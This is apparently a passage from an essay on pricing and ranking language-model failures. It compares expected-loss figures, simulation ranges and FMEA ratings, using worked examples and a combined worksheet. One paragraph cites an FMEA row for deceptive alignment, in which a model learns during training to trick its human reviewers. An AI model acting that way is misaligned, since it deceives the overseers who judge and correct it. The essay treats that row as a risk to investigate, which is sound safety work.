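The comparison favors expected loss, because the invented losses are both its input and the standard for judging the other methods, but it still shows how much the methods can disagree about the same facts. Expected losses can also be added together, which is useful in practice. These five total $19.73 per 1,000 answers, or about $11,800 a day at 600,000 queries. By contrast, according to the international risk standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, one limit of risk matrices is that nobody can say how many low risks equal a medium one.

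Kmenta and Ishii brought this approach to FMEA in *Scenario-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis Using Expected Cost*. They criticize the RPN and also object that analyzing each part of a system and each phase of its life separately makes related risks hard to combine. They analyze scenarios, each of which is a chain from a cause to its final effect, with a probability and a cost.

Separating scenarios is useful when one failure can have different outcomes. D's average loss of $50 could mean that 99 of every 100 missed failures cost nothing and the hundredth costs $5,000. A single row would hide this, but a separate row for the costly scenario would show a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 × 0.01, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and a loss of $5,000. The expected loss is still $0.75 per 1,000 answers, but the team can now look for a control that stops the costly cases.

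The failure mode with the largest expected loss is not always the best one to work on. *Economic Impact Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Brennan, 2017) ranks risks by how much a corrective action would reduce the cost of failure, and includes only actions that pay for themselves. At 600,000 queries a day, C costs $5,400 a day and E costs $3,000. If the only available remedy for C prevents a tenth of its failures, it saves $540 a day. A remedy that prevents nine tenths of E's failures saves $2,700 a day. If each remedy costs $1,000 a day to run, only the one for E saves more than it costs.

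### Carrying the uncertainty through

An expected loss of $5.00 looks exact even if every number behind it is a guess. The simulations that Krisper recommends show the uncertainty. He would present their results as a loss exceedance curve, which gives the probability that the loss will exceed each amount, and compare the curve with the losses the organization is willing to bear. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) recommends similar simulations for AI investments, where past data may be scarce.

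For example, suppose the team has measured C's probability to within a factor of 1.2 and has to guess E's to within a factor of 10. For both, it knows the missed share to within a factor of 1.4. It knows C's loss to within a factor of 3 and E's to within a factor of 10. If these are independent 95% ranges and the logarithm of each input follows a normal curve centered on the stated value, the ranges combine like this:

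| | C | E |
|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate per 1,000 answers | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| 95% range | $2.80 to $29 | $0.19 to $132 |
| Average over the whole range | $10.70 | $20.20 |
| Chance that the expected loss exceeds $50 | 0.2% | 8% |

Although E's middle estimate is lower than C's, its average is now almost twice as high because guesses can be wrong by large factors. If E's loss is really ten times the estimate, the team has underestimated it by $45, but if it is a tenth of the estimate, the team has overestimated it by only $4.50. There is still a 63% chance that C costs more. A team that multiplied its best guesses would rank C first and miss the case for investigating E.

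### Objections to expected loss

The most common objection is that losses are hard to price. For manufactured parts, warranty and repair records help. *Cost consequence of failure in failure mode and effect analysis* (2017) modeled the standard costs when a car's electronic control module fails in service, and used simulation to estimate an average cost for each severity level. A language model's developer seldom has such records, and many of the losses fall on users. A company that counts only its own refunds and lawsuits will price an injury too low. Teams that won't put a price on injuries can leave them out of the sum and count them separately, for instance as expected injuries per million answers.

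Averages can also hide rare, very large losses. After the checks, E causes a $5,000 loss about 0.6 times a day, which averages $3,000 a day. A failure that escapes the checks once in a billion queries and costs $5 million has the same average. It would happen about once every four and a half years, with a 20% chance in any one year, and a single case could bankrupt a small company. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that expected values do in principle include extreme events, but that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. Reporting that probability beside the average addresses much of this problem, provided someone has thought of the extreme event.

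The hardest objection to answer is that made-up inputs can look like measurements. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* relies on expert judgment to turn test results into risk estimates, and warns that experts have their own biases. Suitable experts were scarce, so the study used human experts for only one of its risk models, which covers ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized businesses. Language models took the experts' place for the others. Simulation shows what a guess implies but can't correct a bad one, and a narrow range around a wrong value is worse than a "medium" rating that is openly imprecise.

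### When ratings are enough

These objections are part of the case for ordinal methods, which work with little data. Touzet and colleagues give an example FMEA row for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns during training to produce answers that trick its human reviewers. They describe the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. Nobody has a failure rate for this, and any number would mostly reflect its author's opinion. The row is still useful as a reason to investigate further, which is how Touzet and colleagues use it. Its priority on the action priority table would be high for any occurrence rating above 1.

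Ratings also give a meeting some structure. Talbot (2018) finds risk matrices very effective for getting timely results from a facilitated workshop, but warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep the matrix to start a discussion, and object only to treating its output as the decision. Even Wheeler, who says he never uses FMEAs, grants that one can reveal oversights before production, when there are no data.

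Krisper is more skeptical. He cites the argument that talking about risks gives people a sense of achievement whether or not their decisions improve, and that only measured results can show whether they do. He admits that feedback is a problem for quantitative methods too, because years can pass before a risk materializes. Frequent language-model failures show up much sooner, so a team that predicts a rate of 1.5% can check it within days, though it may never get a good check on E.

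Finally, a supplier may have no choice of method. One of Wheeler's readers reports that customers, especially carmakers, often require FMEAs, and a customer who asks for action priorities will probably not accept a loss exceedance curve instead.

### A worksheet with both

A team can satisfy such a customer and still keep its measurements by recording the probability, its range, its unit and the rating together. For C and E, the entries might look like this:

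| Entry | C | E |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and mix | Per query, ordinary traffic, 600,000 a day | Per query, ordinary traffic, 600,000 a day |
| Evidence | Measured: 150 failures in 10,000 answers | Judged: two engineers |
| Probability | 0.015 (0.013 to 0.018) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁵) |
| Occurrence (two-thirds-decade scale) | 8 | 2 (1 to 3) |
| Severity, with loss if missed | 5: $2 ($0.67 to $6) | 10: $5,000 ($500 to $50,000) |
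| Detection, with share missed | 10: 30% (21% to 42%) | 10: 50% (36% to 70%) |
| Action priority | High | High (low if occurrence is 1) |
| Expected loss per 1,000 answers | $9.00 ($2.80 to $29) | $5.00 ($0.19 to $132) |

The team should enter the probability first and let a formula assign the rating. If the customer's occurrence table differs, the formula should assign a rating on that table too. If a failure mode has no usable probability estimate, the team can enter a rating with a note on the evidence and leave the loss blank.

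The main drawback is that people may pick whichever of the worksheet's two rankings suits them. The team should decide in advance what each is for. One workable rule is to use the action priority to decide which rows need a response, and the expected loss to decide which of those to fix first. Someone should also review every row with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its expected loss.

E's row shows why the worksheet should include the ranges. E's action priority is high if its probability is at least one in a million and low otherwise, and the engineers' range includes values above and below that threshold. The team should treat E's priority as high until it has better evidence.
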